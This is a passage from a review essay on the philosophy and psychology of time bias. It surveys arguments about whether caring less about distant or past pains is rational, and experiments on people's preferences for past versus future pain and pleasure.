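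Favoring oneself can also conflict with favoring the near future. *Time Bias and Altruism* argues that near-biased people must sometimes put strangers first, because they may favor their own present interests over those of strangers only up to a limit. Suppose the limit is a factor of ten, and a woman gives her own pain in thirty years a twentieth of the weight of her pain today. A stranger's pain today must then count for at least a tenth as much as her own pain today, and so at least twice as much as her own pain in thirty years.

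### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. The prospect of pain on a future Tuesday never bothers him, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that he himself will suffer, that the pain will be worse, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

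Since this man may seem too bizarre to be instructive, Parfit compares him with another who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. The second man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit cannot see how a pain 53 weeks away could deserve half as much concern as a pain 52 weeks away. He thinks the same about a man who gives generously to disaster victims within a mile of his home but cares little about those just beyond it.

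In ordinary near-bias, concern falls gradually with distance, without a sudden cutoff, and Parfit says that this is "perhaps defensible" as a reason for caring less. The Tuesday case therefore supports premise 1 much better than premise 2. Someone could agree that a rational person ignores arbitrary differences, and that the day of the week is an arbitrary difference, but deny that nearness is.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. A 2009 blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Street asks what the man is like on Tuesdays. If his preferences change at midnight, then on other days he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement, almost as if a new person had taken over his body. Parfit describes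 him this way, so his trouble could come from this conflict with himself rather than from an arbitrary attitude to Tuesdays.

Street therefore also considers a man, called Indy in the post, who is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday arrives. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the pain of hot coals, and does not suffer in the ordinary way. She argues that he is not obviously irrational once we imagine his experience in detail.

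The reply is that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, so he isn't really indifferent to suffering then. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. The post suggests a test in which he could suffer on a Tuesday. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that first convinces him that it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

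This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. But the case against the man still rests on an intuition that his preference is irrational, and some philosophers hold a theory that implies this intuition is mistaken.

### Whether preferences need reasons

David Hume held that reason is concerned with truth and falsity, and that a preference cannot be false. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". If basic preferences need no reasons, then premise 1 is false and Proximus is not irrational.

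Followers of Hume can still criticize a preference that depends on a false belief, or a set of preferences that is inconsistent. Podgorski gives the example of preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. But someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason is not inconsistent.

Podgorski uses this distinction against Sullivan, who calls her principle an "elementary requirement of consistency and coherence". He replies that a preference without a reason need not conflict with anything else a person wants. Sullivan's principle requires a justification for each preference, which fits the view that being rational means responding correctly to reasons, but not the view that it means having coherent attitudes. The reply seems right, and it matters because many more philosophers think rationality requires coherence than think it requires a reason for every preference.

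Premise 1 also conflicts with views less radical than Hume's. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue that some grounds for a preference are rationally neutral, counting neither for nor against it, and that a person may act on them. Other philosophers think that a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. On that view, Garfield's strong wish to avoid pain on Mondays makes Monday pain worse for him than other pain, and so gives him a reason to avoid it. Podgorski admits that there is something odd about a preference that justifies itself, but points out that the usual restrictions on this theory do not exclude Garfield's desire, because it is about his own life, fully informed and one he is happy to have.

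Parfit agrees with Hume that some attitudes can't be irrational, such as loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk. But he thinks preferences between possible pains are open to criticism. He imagines someone who wants to be in great pain at some future time, knowing that he will hate it and that it will bring him no benefit. Most people would call this desire irrational although it involves no false belief. It is a better example against Hume than the Tuesday man because it doesn't depend on when the pain occurs. For the same reason, it can't show that caring more about the near future is arbitrary, so someone who rejects Hume's view because of it can still ask whether there is a good reason to care less about the distant future.

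### Concern that follows psychological connections

The reason for caring less about one's distant future that philosophers discuss most comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. A person will still have many of her current memories, beliefs, desires and intentions tomorrow, but usually fewer in forty years. Parfit called these direct links between a person now and later *psychological connectedness*. If a person's concern for her future should depend on how strong the links are, she may rationally care less about what happens to her in forty years.

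This would not justify *pure* near-bias, because the reduced concern would depend on the connections and not on the passage of time, and connections do not always weaken with time. Podgorski imagines someone who is about to have a severe hormonal disturbance that will change his personality for a week. He is more closely connected to himself next month than to himself in three days, so on this view he should care more about the later time. The view also implies that people with Alzheimer's disease may discount their futures more steeply than others, and that someone whose psychology never changed would have no reason to discount.

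It is also unclear why weaker connections should make a pain matter less. Jeff McMahan supports the idea with the case of a twenty-year-old whose disease will kill him within five years. A treatment would let him live happily to eighty, but it would erase his memories and radically change his personality and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and he attributes this to the weak connections between the patient and the person he would become.

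Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment. Those who would refuse may do so because they care more about finishing their current projects and about the people they love than about the goals they would acquire later. That does not require them to give less weight to later pleasure.

He tests the two explanations with a variation on Jekyll and Hyde. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while under the pill's influence.

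Suppose a patient in McMahan's case turns down sixty good years for five equally good ones solely because of weak connections. He must be giving each weakly connected year less than a twelfth of the normal weight. At that rate, Jekyll's two hours would count for less than ten minutes, and he should choose the longer operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter one. A defender could reply that Jekyll gets his memories back and McMahan's patient does not, but would then have to explain why this should affect how much an hour of pain matters while Jekyll is on the pill.

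Sullivan gives a more ordinary example, in which a stressed, outgoing lawyer becomes quiet and calm on a meditation retreat. She thinks he has no less reason beforehand to care how he will fare there. Campbell replies that the lawyer may always have had a calm side that only a retreat brings out, in which case his connections have not weakened. If the retreat did remove all his present goals and intentions, caring less about that future self might not seem so irrational.

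Richard Pettigrew defends this kind of discounting by analogy with the well-known objection that utilitarianism alienates a person from her own projects by requiring her to weigh everyone's interests equally. Being neutral between all one's future selves might be alienating in the same way. Podgorski replies by imagining a future self who loves competitive underwater hockey. He would find it alienating to have to care now about winning those matches, but not to have to care about that self's philosophical work, since he shares that interest. This suggests discounting particular goals rather than a whole future self. Since people want pleasure and not pain throughout their lives, the argument gives them little reason to discount future pleasure and pain.

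### Dorsey's comparison with friends and family

Dale Dorsey defends caring less about one's distant future by appealing to people's attitudes toward their own earlier and later selves. Morality seems to allow people to give extra weight to people they have special relationships with, such as parents and partners. Dorsey argues that a person may likewise give extra weight to the time-slices of herself with which she has a similar bond, and that most people have stronger bonds with their nearer selves.

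Podgorski looks for a feature of these relationships that could play the same role within one life. People may owe their parents a debt for raising them, but a person owes her future selves nothing for what they have done for her. Friends have shared experiences and made implicit promises to each other, but a person has no more shared experiences with herself next week than with herself in thirty years.

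Dorsey could answer that caring deeply about someone is itself a reason to favor them. Podgorski thinks this depends on what caring involves. If it means only giving extra weight to someone's interests, then any favoritism justifies itself, including favoritism toward people with green eyes. If it means something more like love, it is a better justification, but near-bias is no evidence that people love their next-week selves more than their elderly selves. This objection seems strong. Near-bias might still be justified for a person who feels closer to her nearer selves, but most near-biased choices, such as wanting a dessert today, do not seem to involve that feeling.

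### Whether only one form of near-bias is permissible

Economists usually ask instead which *form* of discounting is acceptable. Callender points out that Samuelson did not think people ought to follow the exponential formula. It became a standard of rationality only after Strotz's result about preference reversals, because economists regard preferences that others could exploit as a serious failing. Hume's followers can accept this objection to non-exponential discounting, since they also criticize inconsistent preferences.

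Arif Ahmed uses the same standard against discounting by connectedness. He models a person whose psychological connections fade at different rates and shows that her overall discount rate will not be constant. Suppose half of her concern depends on connections that lose 50 percent of their strength each year, and half on connections that lose 10 percent. Her concern falls by 30 percent in the first year and by about 24 percent in the second. After ten years, when almost only the slower-fading connections remain, it falls by about 10 percent a year. This is close to a hyperbolic curve, and if she applies the same curve afresh each year, her plans will reverse. Podgorski thinks the mathematics is unnecessary because there was never reason to expect memories and values to fade at a constant rate.

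But a person who grew more patient over the years could avoid reversals, so Ahmed needs to show that rationality forbids growing more patient in this way. He argues that it would make her attitude to a delay depend on the date, and asks why how long she has already lived should affect her concern for her future self. Podgorski replies that she need not think it *should*, because a change in attitude can be permissible without a reason that requires it. Someone who discounts by connectedness may also know that she is changing faster at one time of life than at another, which would explain why her attitude to a delay changes without giving dates any importance.

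Callender suggests that the best argument for treating every date alike appeals to time neutrality. But a defender of exponential near-bias can hardly use that argument, because neutrality would rule out all near-bias. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Preston Greene concludes that Callender's arguments best support the claim that anyone who thinks near-bias is permissible should also permit the kind that makes plans reverse. This makes the economists' position look unstable, although they can still recommend exponential discounting to anyone who wants to avoid being exploited.

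### Sullivan's Success Principle

Sullivan's other argument uses her *Success Principle*, which states that a rational agent always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. A near-biased person sometimes prefers a smaller good now to a larger one later. This preference violates the principle because the rest of her life would go better with the larger good.

Podgorski's objection to similar arguments is that rationality does not require people to care only about their own good. An artist may rationally give up some happiness to make something beautiful. If she may care about art, it is hard to see why Proximus may not care about when his pains occur, unless there is something wrong with caring about timing in particular. The arbitrariness argument is meant to show that there is, but if it succeeds, the Success Principle is not needed to condemn near-bias.

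Some philosophers reply that the principle describes only *prudential* rationality, the part of rationality that concerns a person's own interests. This makes the principle easier to accept but weakens the conclusion. Podgorski observes that we could invent a "Monday-prudential rationality" to describe what makes sense for someone with a special concern for Mondays. Sullivan must show that prudential rationality has an authority that this invention lacks, and that no other part of rationality allows Proximus's preference.

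Another argument for waiting is that a person who waits is compensated later for what she gives up now. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* objects that this gives present losses and later gains equal weight, which near-biased people reject. The Success Principle raises the same question of weighting, since applying it requires deciding how to add up the good and bad parts of the life ahead. However, Parfit thought that every plausible theory of self-interest gives the same answer here, and Proximus admits that the postponed pain is worse for him but replies that he cares about more than what is better or worse for him.

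Campbell finds a conflict between the Success Principle and Sullivan's claim that differences in time are arbitrary. In Parfit's hospital case, the patient's life *from now on* will go better if he has already had the ten-hour operation, so by the Success Principle he should hope for that. But if the difference between past and future is arbitrary, as Sullivan believes, he should hope that he is going to have the one-hour operation instead. Campbell proposes that Sullivan replace "her life from now on" with "her life as a whole" in the principle. This removes the conflict and leaves the argument against near-bias intact, but people who care less about the past will not accept the new principle.

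### Are time-biased people less happy?

If near-bias makes lives go worse, near-biased people might be less happy on average. Earlier studies give some reason to expect this. People who discount the future steeply are more likely to smoke, use drugs, save too little and exercise too little, and a 2020 study found that people with lower discount rates were more satisfied with their lives. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* cites this evidence and then tests the link directly.

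The researchers surveyed 1,080 US residents online and kept 930 after excluding those who left questions unanswered or failed attention checks. Participants imagined that they were halfway through a three-year job at a company that provides bland lunches every day, except for one day when it serves either their favorite lunch or the one they most dislike. They rated how strongly they would prefer one time for this lunch over another, comparing tomorrow with three months from now, yesterday with tomorrow, and now with some other time. They then completed five questionnaires on optimism, satisfaction with life, recent good and bad feelings, overall happiness, and aspects of psychological wellbeing such as autonomy and self-acceptance.

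Near-bias had no detectable link with any of these. In the group that imagined a favorite lunch, for example, near-biased people averaged 19.99 on a life-satisfaction scale from 5 to 35, and those with no preference averaged 19.73. The researchers also found no link with present-bias.

The results for future-bias were mixed:

| Measure | Who scored higher | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Future-biased people, compared with neutral people | 22.51 and 20.60 |
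| Control over one's surroundings | Future-biased people, compared with past-biased people | 25.39 and 22.60 |
| Self-acceptance | Future-biased people, compared with past-biased people | 26.16 and 22.54 |
| Overall happiness | Past-biased people, compared with future-biased people | 4.49 and 4.10 |

Only 72 participants were past-biased, and they were happier only in the group that imagined a favorite lunch, which included 31 of them. On the questionnaires, older people scored higher than younger people on optimism and recent feelings but lower on autonomy and self-acceptance, so it would be unwise to treat a high score on any one scale as a measure of how well someone's life is going.

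The finding about near-bias is also weaker evidence against Sullivan than it may seem. The two lunches were equally good, so the survey could not distinguish people who would accept a worse lunch to have it sooner from people who use nearness only to break a tie, and so lose nothing by it. Participants also judged their lives from the present, when a near-biased person may not yet have felt the consequences of her choices or may give little weight to those still to come. The researchers looked for a stronger effect among older participants, who would have had longer to feel the consequences, and did not find one.

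Even a reliable link between future-bias and wellbeing would not show that people have a reason to be future-biased. The link might exist because people who pay more attention to the future, which they can still change, do better in life and also come to care less about past experiences. The researchers compare this to a world in which getting fit turns people green. People there would have a reason to get fit, but no reason to press a button that only turned them green.

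## What people prefer when pain or pleasure could be past or future

The survey about workplace lunches compared a past meal with an equally good or bad one in the future. Parfit's hospital case involves a stronger preference, because the patient hopes that the operation is already over even though the past one would have lasted ten times as long. Experimenters have tested both kinds of preference, and most have found that people prefer a past pain to an equal future one. They disagree about how much extra past pain people would accept.

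### Putting a price on past and future work

In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people what would be fair pay for five hours of boring data entry. Those who imagined doing the work in the future asked for 60 percent more than those who imagined having already done it. But people who priced both past and future work valued them equally. The researchers concluded that people regard the difference as irrational once they notice it.

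This is only indirect evidence of future-bias, since no one was asked whether they would prefer the work to be in the past or the future. The pattern also depends on the amounts involved. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate varied the size and timing of past and future payoffs in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events* and found that the usual preference for future payoffs can reverse.

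### Equal amounts

In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) described pairs of people and asked, "Who would you rather be?" In one pair, Annie had a painful injection yesterday and Betty will have one tomorrow. All 38 adults whose answers counted chose the person whose pain was past. For pleasures, such as a free meal at an excellent restaurant, 36 of 39 chose the person who still had it to come.

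Children gave similar answers from the age of seven. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 79 percent preferred past pain and 83 percent preferred future pleasure. In a version with simpler wording and comprehension checks, 73 percent of four- and five-year-olds preferred past pain, but only 31 percent preferred future pleasure. One child explained, "I want the donuts first because they're delicious."

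Wheeler (2016), in *Preference for Past Pain*, used a simplified version of Parfit's case. She told 151 people online that they needed a safe and only somewhat painful two-hour operation, which they might have had yesterday or might have tomorrow. Of these people, 89 percent preferred yesterday, 3 percent preferred tomorrow, and the rest did not mind. The preference for future pleasure was weaker. Of 202 people offered a two-hour evening of television and films chosen to suit them, 62 percent wanted it in the future.

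Wheeler also tested whether such preferences depend on the calendar date or on the present moment. She asked 454 people to choose between a four-hour operation on Tuesday, December 8, and a two-hour operation on Thursday, December 10. Some answered on Monday of that week, some on Wednesday and some on Friday.

| Day of answering | Preferred four hours on Tuesday | Preferred two hours on Thursday |
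|---|---|---|
| Monday, both ahead | 10% | 82% |
| Wednesday, one past and one ahead | 53% | 40% |
| Friday, both past | 20% | 65% |

Different people answered on each day, so the experiment does not show that anyone changed their mind. But the operations had the same dates and lengths throughout, and only their relation to the present differed. A general preference for having pain early cannot explain the result, because Tuesday was also the earlier date for the people who answered on Monday.

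### Larger amounts in the past

Lee and colleagues then increased the number of past events. They asked participants who preferred one past injection to one future injection whether they would still prefer two past injections, then four, and so on up to ten. In every age group, and for pleasures as well as pains, people most often switched as soon as there were two past events. A minority said they would switch only above ten or never. The researchers suspected that starting with equal amounts had drawn attention to the change, so they tested 100 new adults starting with two past events against one future event. Two was again the most common switching point. *Bias Towards the Future* reports that roughly half of adults switched at the first opportunity.

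Greene and colleagues got a very different result for pain. Their 302 participants imagined being halfway through a ten-year space voyage on which a machine serves bland meals and, either once or ten times, the traveler's most disliked meal. The traveler wakes from a dream and for a moment cannot remember whether they have eaten the disliked meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or will eat it once, tomorrow. Other participants read the same story about a favorite meal, and some read about an astronaut called Freddie instead of themselves.

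Among those imagining their own disliked meals, 62.5 percent preferred the ten past meals and 18.2 percent preferred the single future one. For favorite meals, 65.7 percent preferred the ten past meals and 12.9 percent preferred the single future one. Most people therefore preferred the larger number of meals in the past, even when they disliked the meals.

People may have a future-bias that is too weak to outweigh ten past pleasures. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2022) tested a smaller difference in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* and found that most people preferred one future pleasure to two past ones.

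### The weights behind the majorities

Suppose one person had all three of these majority preferences. Let a meal tomorrow have weight 1 and each past meal have weight p.

- Preferring ten past pains to one future pain requires 10p < 1, so p is below 0.1.
- Preferring ten past pleasures to one future pleasure requires 10p > 1, so p is above 0.1.
- Preferring one future pleasure to two past pleasures requires 2p < 1, so p is below 0.5.

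No single value of p satisfies all three conditions. The formula for V(k) gives equal weight to pain and pleasure that occur at the same time, so it cannot describe this person. Her preferences require a weight below 0.1 for past pain and a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 for past pleasure. These weights would be averages, because nine of the ten past meals were spread over the earlier part of the voyage, and she might care less about the older ones.

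But there may be few such people. Each participant in the ten-to-one experiment answered about pain or pleasure, but not both. If the two groups were alike, the percentages imply that at least 28 percent of people would choose the ten past events in both cases. The others might well have a single weight.

The range for pleasure may also describe only a minority of people. In a group of 100, for example, 40 might give past pleasure no weight, 40 full weight and 20 a weight of 0.3. Sixty would then prefer ten past pleasures to one future pleasure, and sixty would prefer one future pleasure to two past ones. Both majorities would appear even though only 20 people have a weight between 0.1 and 0.5.

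Measuring how much weight a person gives past pain relative to future pain requires asking that person about several amounts, as Wheeler did. She took the 134 people who preferred the two-hour operation to be past and had them choose between a two-hour operation tomorrow and increasingly long past operations.

| Length of past operation | Still preferred it | Weight on past pain must be below |
|---|---|---|
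| 4 hours | 61% | 0.5 |
| 6 hours | 47% | 0.33 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 0.25 |
| 10 hours | 31% | 0.2 |
| 16 hours | 31% | 0.125 |

Over a third stopped preferring the past operation as soon as it was twice as long, and almost everyone who accepted ten hours also accepted sixteen, so an average would describe neither group well. Afterwards, 39 percent agreed that they would prefer a past operation "no matter how painful or long it was", although only 31 percent had accepted sixteen hours, so some people apparently agreed with the general statement after rejecting a particular case of it.

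Sullivan's suggestion that people give no weight to past pain and pleasure may be true of some of Wheeler's participants about pain, but it is not true of most people in any of these studies of larger past amounts, except possibly the astronauts with their disliked meals. Even among the astronauts, support for the past option seems to have been weaker, averaging 4.91 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 in an earlier study by the same team that used equal amounts.

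### Testing Parfit's own case

Wheeler's operation was much milder than Parfit's, and no drug removed the memory of it. In a conference presentation, *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?*, Weijers (2019) reports tests closer to Parfit's original. His participants, mostly students in California and New Zealand, had to choose one of two options.

| Version | Participants | Preferred more pain, all past |
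|---|---|---|
| Parfit's case: ten hours yesterday or one hour today | 91 | 71% |
| The same hours, described more simply | 79 | 28% |
| Five hours yesterday or one hour today, described simply | 87 | 28% |
| Parfit's case without amnesia: five hours yesterday, or two yesterday and one today | 67 | 84% |

Most of these students responded to Parfit's story as he expected. But when the same choice between ten hours of past pain and one hour of future pain was described more simply, most participants gave the opposite answer.

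Weijers suggests that the amnesia makes the past operation seem as if it never happened. The amnesia cannot explain the difference between the first two rows, because the patient would also forget the pain in the simpler version. For the case without amnesia, he suggests that people avoid the option with two separate episodes of pain and pay little attention to the number of hours. This case also requires a weaker bias than the others, but that alone seems unlikely to account for a rise from 28 to 84 percent. An experiment that changed only the number of episodes would test his explanation better.

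### Why the studies disagree

The studies of pain disagree mainly when the past pain is much larger than the future pain. When it is twice as large, about half of adults in Lee and colleagues' experiments still prefer the past pain, as do between 53 and 61 percent of people choosing for themselves in Wheeler's. Most of the imagined astronauts accepted ten times as much past pain, but only 41 of Wheeler's 151 participants accepted eight times as much.

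Memory explains some of this, since people may choose one future injection to avoid living with the memory of ten past ones. One adult in Lee and colleagues' first experiment made a similar point about a past pleasure: "Annie can enjoy the memory and share her experience with others today."

Lee, Shardlow and colleagues, in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, asked participants to imagine recovering from Denboravirus, a fictitious illness that causes headaches and a week of memory loss. To prevent another infection, doctors had either given them ten very painful injections during the illness or would give them one the following week, but participants didn't know which. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that adults who believed the memory loss was permanent tended to prefer the ten past injections. Those who expected their memories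 to return were split, and most of those who chose the single injection said that one painful event was better than having to remember ten.

But most participants still preferred to have had ten bad meals, even though the astronaut has forgotten only for a moment and will presumably soon remember them. A disliked meal may leave less troubling memories than an injection, so both results could be right. Memory alone does not explain Weijers's results, since the pain was forgotten in both the full and the simpler versions of Parfit's case.

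The wording of the question may also affect the answers. *Bias Towards the Future* suggests that "Who would you rather be?" invites people to compare two lives from outside, which makes the life with less pain the obvious choice. People who imagine waking up and waiting for news are more likely to think about what is still to come. This would fit the effect of Parfit's full story. Wheeler tried to shift people's point of view by asking some of them, on a Wednesday, to imagine how they would feel on Friday or would have felt on Monday. The share preferring four hours on Tuesday to two hours on Thursday was 54 percent among people not asked to do this, and 43 and 40 percent in the other two groups. But the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically reliable, so this is weak support.

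### A study in which people wanted pain ahead of them

In the earlier study of equal amounts, participants rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I would prefer to learn that" the disliked meal came yesterday. Most preferred the bad meal to be past. But the researchers worried that some people who did not care about the timing might have marked "strongly disagree", which would look like a preference for the opposite. So in *Why are people so darn past biased?*, they kept the story but had people answer on a slider. It ran from a strong preference that the meal came yesterday to a strong preference that it would come tomorrow, with no preference in the middle.

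The team predicted that, as before, most people would want the disliked meal in the past and the favorite meal in the future. But 69.4 percent of the 49 people who read about the disliked meal preferred it to come tomorrow, and only 18.4 percent preferred it to have come yesterday. This is *past-bias*, the reverse of future-bias. Of the 52 people who read about the favorite meal, 67.3 percent preferred tomorrow, as predicted.

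The researchers suggest that moving a slider makes people feel they are choosing when the meal happens, which leads them to think about what they could do about it. An astronaut who knows a horrible meal is coming tomorrow can save some of today's bland food. If the meal was yesterday, it is too late to do that. People who reason this way prefer the bad meal in the future because they expect it to be less bad then, so their preference is not a pure time bias.

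In one example, a patient forgot to take a pill before surgery and so suffered ten times as much pain as necessary. The hospital had refused to postpone the operation by a day. Many people in the patient's position might wish it had agreed, even though the operation would then still be ahead of them. As in Parfit's case, the choice is between ten units of past pain and one unit of future pain, but here the patient could have reduced the pain by taking the pill.

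This explanation is plausible, but participants were not asked why they answered as they did, and the relevant group had fewer than fifty people. If the explanation is right, the effect should also be weaker for pains that people can do nothing about. The results of Wheeler and of Lee and colleagues fit this prediction, because their participants overwhelmingly preferred operations and injections to be in the past, even though they too chose directly between two options.

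### Preferences about other people's pain

Parfit thought that the preference for pain to be in the past disappears when we think about someone we love who is far away. The philosopher Caspar Hare added that it returns when we are with that person. He imagines a daughter on the other side of the world who either had a very painful operation yesterday or will have a less painful one tomorrow. Hare expects most parents to hope for tomorrow's less painful operation if they are at home, but for yesterday's more painful one if they are sitting beside her.

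Several experiments have compared preferences for oneself with preferences for others. The table gives the share who preferred the larger pain in the past.

| Experiment | Choice | For oneself | For someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | Four hours yesterday or two tomorrow | 61% | 35% for a friend, 34% for a stranger |
| Greene and colleagues | Ten past disliked meals or one future | 62.5% | 77.1% for Freddie |
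| Weijers | Ten hours yesterday or one today | 28% or 71%, depending on wording | 9% for one's mother |

Wheeler's experiment is the best evidence for Parfit's prediction, because she randomly assigned 449 people to think about themselves, a friend or a stranger. People in her studies were less future-biased about others than about themselves, but many were not neutral. About a third of those thinking about others still preferred the longer past operation. When the past and future operations both lasted two hours, 65 percent wanted a stranger to have had hers already, and 31 percent did not mind.

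Greene and colleagues found no such drop, and most of their participants were future-biased about a third person when the amounts were equal. They suggest that their stories make it easier to adopt the other person's point of view. Their participants learned about Freddie's voyage and his tastes, while Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson's participants knew nothing about the stranger whose pay they recommended, and they recommended the same amount for past and future work. But feeling close to someone does not seem to be enough to prevent the drop. Wheeler's participants felt almost as connected to their friend as to themselves (61 and 64 out of 100), but their preferences about the friend resembled those about the stranger.

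Weijers's tests gave less support to Hare's prediction about the bedside. When 100 people imagined being near their mother, only 9 preferred that she had suffered for ten hours yesterday rather than for one hour later today. But in another group, 81 percent preferred that she had suffered for five hours yesterday rather than for two hours yesterday and one today. As in Parfit's own cases, how the pain was divided seems to have mattered more than who suffered it.

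Lee and colleagues also asked participants to predict what someone else would prefer. Adults expected others to share their preferences and to switch at about the same point. This shows that people think the preference is common, but it doesn't show what they would want for another person.

### Good and bad events that are not experiences

People generally seem to care whether good and bad events are past or future, even when the events matter for reasons other than pleasure or pain, although philosophers have often assumed that future-bias applies only to pleasures and pains. For example, having a paper accepted by a good journal is good for a researcher, apart from any pleasure at the news. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, people are less future-biased about such events than about pleasures and pains. But across four groups, which considered good or bad events in their own lives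 or someone else's, fewer than 25 percent of participants had no preference about when the event happened.

### Nearness within the past

People who discount future experiences by their distance from now may discount past ones in the same way. *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event* (Greene, Holcombe and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that people are near-biased only toward the future and found evidence against it. But the researchers did not find that past and future preferences simply mirror each other, and they suggest that several psychological mechanisms shape the two differently.

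Wheeler's results also suggest that near-bias differs between the past and the future. She asked 402 people to choose between an earlier and a later two-hour operation. For some, the operation had happened three days ago or one day ago, and for others it would happen in one day or in three. About 70 percent preferred the earlier operation, with no significant difference between the groups. For past operations, the earlier one is further from now, so this preference fits near-bias, in which a recent pain seems worse than an older one. For future operations, the earlier one is nearer, so the same preference goes against near-bias. People may prefer the earlier future operation because it shortens the dread, and the earlier past one because they have had more time to recover.

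## Reasons offered for caring less about past experiences

Most participants in these experiments preferred a past pain to an equal future one, and many philosophers think this is reasonable. Many of them also think it is irrational to care less about a pain because it is far in the future. Greene and colleagues report that time-neutralists consider this hybrid view untenable. If a pain's distance from now is no reason to care less about it, it is hard to see why its being past should be one.

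The usual case against near-bias seems to apply to bias toward the future as well. Scheffler points out that Rawls, like Sidgwick, asks for impartial concern for "all parts of our life", and a person's past is as much a part of her life as her future. Yet Rawls concludes only that nobody should prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one because the smaller one is nearer.

Defenders of the hybrid view might reply that near-bias is harmful and future-bias is not. *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias* (Latham, Miller and Norton 2023) illustrates this with a labradoodle called Annie. If Annie prefers half a liver cake now to a whole one later, she can act on this preference and end up with less cake. If she would rather have had a very painful dental procedure yesterday than face a milder one tomorrow, she cannot act on that preference. But circular preferences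 are irrational even when nobody is around to exploit them. Likewise, being unable to act on future-bias does not show that it is rational, so philosophers have looked for a reason to care less about the past.

### Whether the passage of time is a reason

A natural reason to care less about a past pain is that it is over. Philosophers who take this literally usually accept the *A-theory*, according to which one moment is objectively present and the present moment keeps changing. According to the rival *B-theory*, events are only earlier or later than one another, and "now" refers to the speaker's position in time, much as "here" refers to a position in space. Schlesinger argued that B-theorists should regard future pain as calmly as past pain. Pearson argues that future-bias is rational and that time must therefore really pass.

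*What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* (Karhu 2022) sets out the usual argument. Pleasures and pains matter because of what they are like when they are present. If time passes, a future pain will be present, and a past pain never will be again. So it makes sense to want pains to be in the past and pleasures to be in the future.

However, yesterday's pain *was* present, and it hurt just as much. To conclude that it deserves less concern now, we must also assume that an experience matters more if it will be present than if it was present. This assumption is very close to what the argument was meant to prove. Karhu notes that many defenders of the argument therefore treat it as a basic fact about rationality that needs no justification, but time-neutralists can deny it.

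The claim that future events approach us while past events recede does not give us a reason to care less about past experiences. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* quotes an objection from Yehezkel, who thinks the claim means only that future events will be closer to the present in the future. That is trivially true, and so is the matching claim that past events were closer to the present in the past. The fact that past events no longer exist would not be a reason either, because if only the present exists, future pains also do not exist. If the past is real and the future is not, as some philosophers believe, that seems to be a reason to care *more* about the past.

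Karhu also doubts that our preferences follow the passage of time. He imagines learning that tomorrow he will travel back to the year 1350 and then suffer ten hours of excruciating pain. The pain lies in the past, but he would dread it as much as the same pain tomorrow. He cares whether a pain lies in his *personal future*, the part of his own life still ahead of him. In ordinary life, a person's personal future always coincides with the future, so only imaginary cases can separate the two.

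The argument from passage is also an awkward basis for the hybrid view. Latham and colleagues point out that if future events are coming toward us, nearer ones will arrive sooner, which could equally support near-bias. A defender could say that only the difference between past and future matters, and that this difference does not come in degrees. But that would suggest giving past pain no weight, and most people give it some.

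The passage of time might still explain why people are future-biased, even if it does not justify the bias. In the experiment on belief in passage, participants read the story about the astronaut's favorite or disliked meal. Half of them also read that the astronaut had discovered that time really passes, and the others that no moment is objectively present. The researchers excluded 433 of their 694 participants, mostly for failing checks on whether they had understood the two descriptions of time, which are hard to grasp.

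Of those who imagined that time passes, 80 percent were future-biased, compared with 64 percent of those who imagined that it does not. But participants' own beliefs about whether our universe is like the one in the story made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that phrases such as "growing ever closer" may have made participants feel as if they were moving through time, or anticipate the meal more vividly. Participants may also have put aside their own beliefs and answered as the astronaut would, in which case believing that time passes could still be part of the cause. It is unlikely to be the main cause, since most people were future-biased even when they imagined a universe where time does not pass.

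People generally have stronger feelings when they anticipate an experience than when they look back on it, and this difference may make them future-biased. It could justify the bias only if the feelings are appropriate. Someone who fears vampires may prefer to sleep with garlic around her neck, but that preference is reasonable only if her fear is. It is clearly reasonable to dread a coming pain, but a time-neutralist will ask why it is not equally reasonable to be distressed by a past one.

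### Whether it matters that we cannot change the past

A simpler suggestion is that people care less about the past because they can do nothing about it. Hume wrote that it is "not strange" that the past never determines the will, since our actions cannot alter it. But as *Future bias in action* points out, he was explaining why the past does not influence our choices, and he treated its weaker effect on our emotions as a separate question.

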